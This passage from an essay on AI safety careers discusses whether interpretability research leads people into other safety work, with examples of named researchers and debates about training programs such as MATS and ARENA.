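Several careers fit this. Hoagy Cunningham trained sparse autoencoders on small models while at MATS. Later, at Anthropic, he worked on probes that detect when someone wants help with biological weapons or cybercrime. Nanda cited this work to 80,000 Hours as evidence that simple methods still work on leading models. Conmy moved to applied interpretability, Bloom to the AI Security Institute, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris to AI control.

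Segerie's experience doesn't fully support either side. He once spent hours on induction heads and felt he understood much more afterwards, a feeling he later distrusted. He then co-founded the French Center for AI Safety and is confident that this reduces risk more than his earlier work did. But he teaches interpretability early in his seminars because it gets students' attention better than carefully prepared sessions on risk.

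These people are easy to find because they became prominent. MATS has surveyed what its alumni do, but the published results don't separate those who started in interpretability from the rest, so they can't show how often such moves happen. Some of these people would have reached the same jobs more directly. Shlegeris, for instance, had worked at an AI safety institute before Redwood took up interpretability.

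For others, the alternative to interpretability was a career outside AI safety rather than a better safety project. The organiser who defended ARENA in a reply to Segerie had done some alignment research before, but none of it had made much of an impression. The organiser wrote in the reply that they had chosen interpretability over a career in finance.
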